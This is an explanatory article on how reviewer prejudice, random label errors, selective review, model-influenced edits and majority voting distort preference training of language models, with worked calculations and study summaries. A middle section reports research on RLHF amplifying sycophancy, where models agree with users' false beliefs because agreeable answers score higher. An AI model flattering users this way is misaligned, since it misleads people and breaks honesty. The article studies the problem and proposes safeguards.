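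In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When asked directly, the model agreed with statements linking "black" to things such as weapons or guilt 49.6% of the time before alignment and 8.1% after. But when it had to pair "black" and "white" with such things, it matched the negative one with "black" 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% after (50% would mean no preference).

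The aligned model tended to interpret the two words as colours, so its learned caution about race may not have taken effect. When the researchers used racially distinctive names instead, the figure was only 38.5%. Some of the increase may therefore reflect associations with the colour black, and the test doesn't show that the model would give Black people worse advice.

More recent models show a different gap. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI had seven models fill in blanks in sentences about social groups. On caste, the models refused 8.7% of the prompts with negative descriptions, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with positive ones, such as "pure". When they answered, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group. Reviewers who object to insults but overlook flattering stereotypes of privileged groups could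 produce this pattern, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

### Random errors and shared prejudice

Reviewers' mistakes affect preference training differently depending on whether they are random or shared. Suppose 90% of reviewers truly prefer answer A to answer B, but hurried clicks flip 20% of the recorded labels at random. The share recorded for A is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

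In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two answers' scores is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share that prefers A. Random flips reduce this difference from 2.20 to 1.05. The model still learns to prefer A, but less strongly.

If the organisation knows the flip rate, it can recover the true share as (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for training a model directly on preferences. The correction can't work at a flip rate of 50%, because the labels then contain no information.

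Preference training tolerates a fair amount of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models, which learn from preferences to score answers. Their accuracy on a standard test was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 72.2% with three quarters randomised, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them randomised.

Suppose that answer A takes a woman's pain seriously and answer B plays it down. Seven in ten reviewers share a prejudice that makes them choose B 90% of the time, while the others choose A 90% of the time. The share of labels favoring A is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the log-odds are −0.66. Training on these labels teaches the model the prejudice. Collecting more labels from the same kind of reviewer only makes the estimate of 34% more precise, and the correction for random flips would lower it to 23%.

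Reviewers may also share a temporary influence. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could push many reviewers' preferences in the same direction. Averaging across reviewers wouldn't remove such a shift. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no new data.

### How training exaggerates a preference

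Reinforcement learning can make a model favour an answer more strongly than the reviewers did. In the standard theory, training changes the odds of giving one answer instead of another as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose the model initially gives A and B equally often, and reviewers' labels have made B's score 0.66 higher than A's. With β = 1, the model gives B 66% of the time, as often as the reviewers chose it. With β = 3, it gives B 88% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, also describes strong optimisation tending to amplify majority views and make answers less varied.

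The scores may exaggerate the reviewers' preferences before this stage. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that models trained on preferences may turn slight patterns in people's choices into much stronger ones.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this theory to explain why models agree with users who are wrong. They cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found in work first released in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. If answers that agree with the user get higher scores on average, training the model to get high scores makes it agree more.

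Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. On those questions, choosing the best-scoring reply from a larger set led to more agreement, while on the rest it led to more correction.

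A reviewer might reward an answer for agreeing with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because the reviewer shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when the person who writes a question also judges the answers. Expert reviewers usually judge answers to other people's questions, but they may share the assumptions of the asker's profession. For example, if a doctor's question assumes that pain is normal in old age, a reviewer who believes the same may reward an answer that accepts the assumption.

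User ratings could further strengthen the habit of agreeing. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which agreeable answers increased users' trust in a model and their preference for it. A possible remedy is to penalise an answer's score whenever it endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement, but didn't test it. Applying the penalty would also require a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when the user only implies a belief.

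### Answers that never reach a reviewer

In the worked example, reviewers see every answer, but many services send them only answers that users complained about or software marked as risky. The effective catch rate is then the share of biased answers that reach reviewers multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch. If only a fifth of the subtly biased answers reach them, the effective catch rate is 1% instead of 5%, and five rounds reduce the subtle bias only from 5% to 4.8%.

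This gap can widen if the organisation trains its selection software on past flags. The software will learn to send reviewers more answers like those they already flag, leaving them even fewer chances to notice anything else. Complaints don't fill the gap either, since a patient who gets a less helpful answer than somebody else will seldom know it.

### Model wording that returns as expert data

A lightly edited draft is mostly the model's own work. If a reviewer changes six words in a 150-word letter, the model wrote 96% of the result, so tuning on the letter mainly teaches the model to write as it already does. If the reviewer missed a belittling phrase, tuning also presents that phrase to the model as an example of expert writing.

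Reviewers' judgements can also shift towards the model's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers choose themes for extracts from community conversations, mostly about vaccination. The majority's choices overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when the workers were unaided, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's answers against each set of choices. The same answers had an F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided choices and 0.79 against the choices that GPT-4's suggestions had influenced. These workers were not specialists, and the themes were open to interpretation, so experts checking facts might be less easily influenced.

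Reviewers who often edit a model's suggestions may still be influenced by them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people who labelled videos accepted only 24.2% of a model's suggestions unchanged, but they may still have kept to the structure of its suggestions.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes one safeguard for labelling text, which is to have people judge before they see the model's labels. The model's labels were still useful afterwards, because people working through large batches had missed about half the cases in many categories. For letters, an organisation could keep both the draft and the edited version, train only on passages that the reviewer changed, and have experts write some replies from scratch.

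### Outvoted objections

Suppose five reviewers compare two answers about travel for wheelchair users. Four prefer the first, but the fifth, the only one who uses a wheelchair, finds it condescending and votes for the second. Keeping all five votes would record 80% support for the first answer, while keeping only the majority's verdict would record 100% and leave no sign in the training data that anyone objected.

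*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which the make-up of a panel and the handling of disagreement both affected the trained model's behavior. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models can predict the majority's preferences well while getting the minority's wrong.

However, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges that when three people split two to one, the person outvoted may simply have misread the text. Keeping the outvoted objection lets an organisation investigate it without having to accept it.

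### How a model can change its reviewers

A model can also influence the people who use it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

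A new group of people then judged each array before seeing the model's answer to it, so they weren't just copying that answer. They chose "sad" for 50.7% of arrays in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead of the model's, showed no such increase.

The experiment also shows that random errors can do more harm than the preference example suggests. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on labels that were correct except for a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it chose "sad" every time. The random labels had no other pattern to learn, so the model matched them most often by always giving the slightly more common one. A small prejudice shared by reviewers could similarly have a larger effect when their other judgements are inconsistent.

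Another test of social bias used pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that had shown white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% beforehand. A comparison group who saw abstract patterns showed no increase.

These were quick judgements by members of the public, and experts with time to check might better resist the model's influence. Glickman and Sharot also didn't retrain the model on the second group's judgements after it had influenced them. The study therefore shows two steps of a feedback loop, but not that bias grows over repeated rounds. The influence can also be beneficial, as in a task about moving dots, where people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

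### Safeguards

Random audits outside the normal queue address selective review because any answer can be chosen, but they don't make reviewers better at noticing bias. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 answers taken after five rounds would contain about 39 biased ones, and the usual reviewers would flag about two of them. The audit therefore needs people or methods that can find what those reviewers miss, such as specialists and counterfactual pairs.

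A fixed bias test set makes rounds comparable, but using only one style of question can mislead. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotypical group in every decision it agreed to make, but in only 57% of the sentences it completed. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, direct questions alone would have given reassuring results. The set therefore needs several formats, including the kind of letter or advice that the system writes. As with regression tests, the questions should stay out of the training data. New questions can go in a separate set so that the old scores remain comparable.

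Comparing fresh reviewers with regular ones can reveal whether long exposure to the system has changed how the regular reviewers judge answers. Both groups would judge the same answers without seeing any AI verdicts. A growing gap between their judgments would be a warning, but it wouldn't show which group was right, because experienced reviewers may also have learned to spot real problems. New reviewers with the same training and background may share the regular reviewers' blind spots, so it helps to recruit some from the groups that the answers concern.

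If an organisation records who objected, it can look for patterns in the objections that were outvoted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably identify the reviewer behind each label, which makes this check difficult. A code for each reviewer is enough to link one person's judgements, and the organisation can store relevant expertise or background separately, with the reviewer's consent. On a small panel, even a code may reveal who objected, so access to these records needs limits. Reviewers who expect trouble for dissenting may stop objecting, and the records will then show agreement that doesn't exist.
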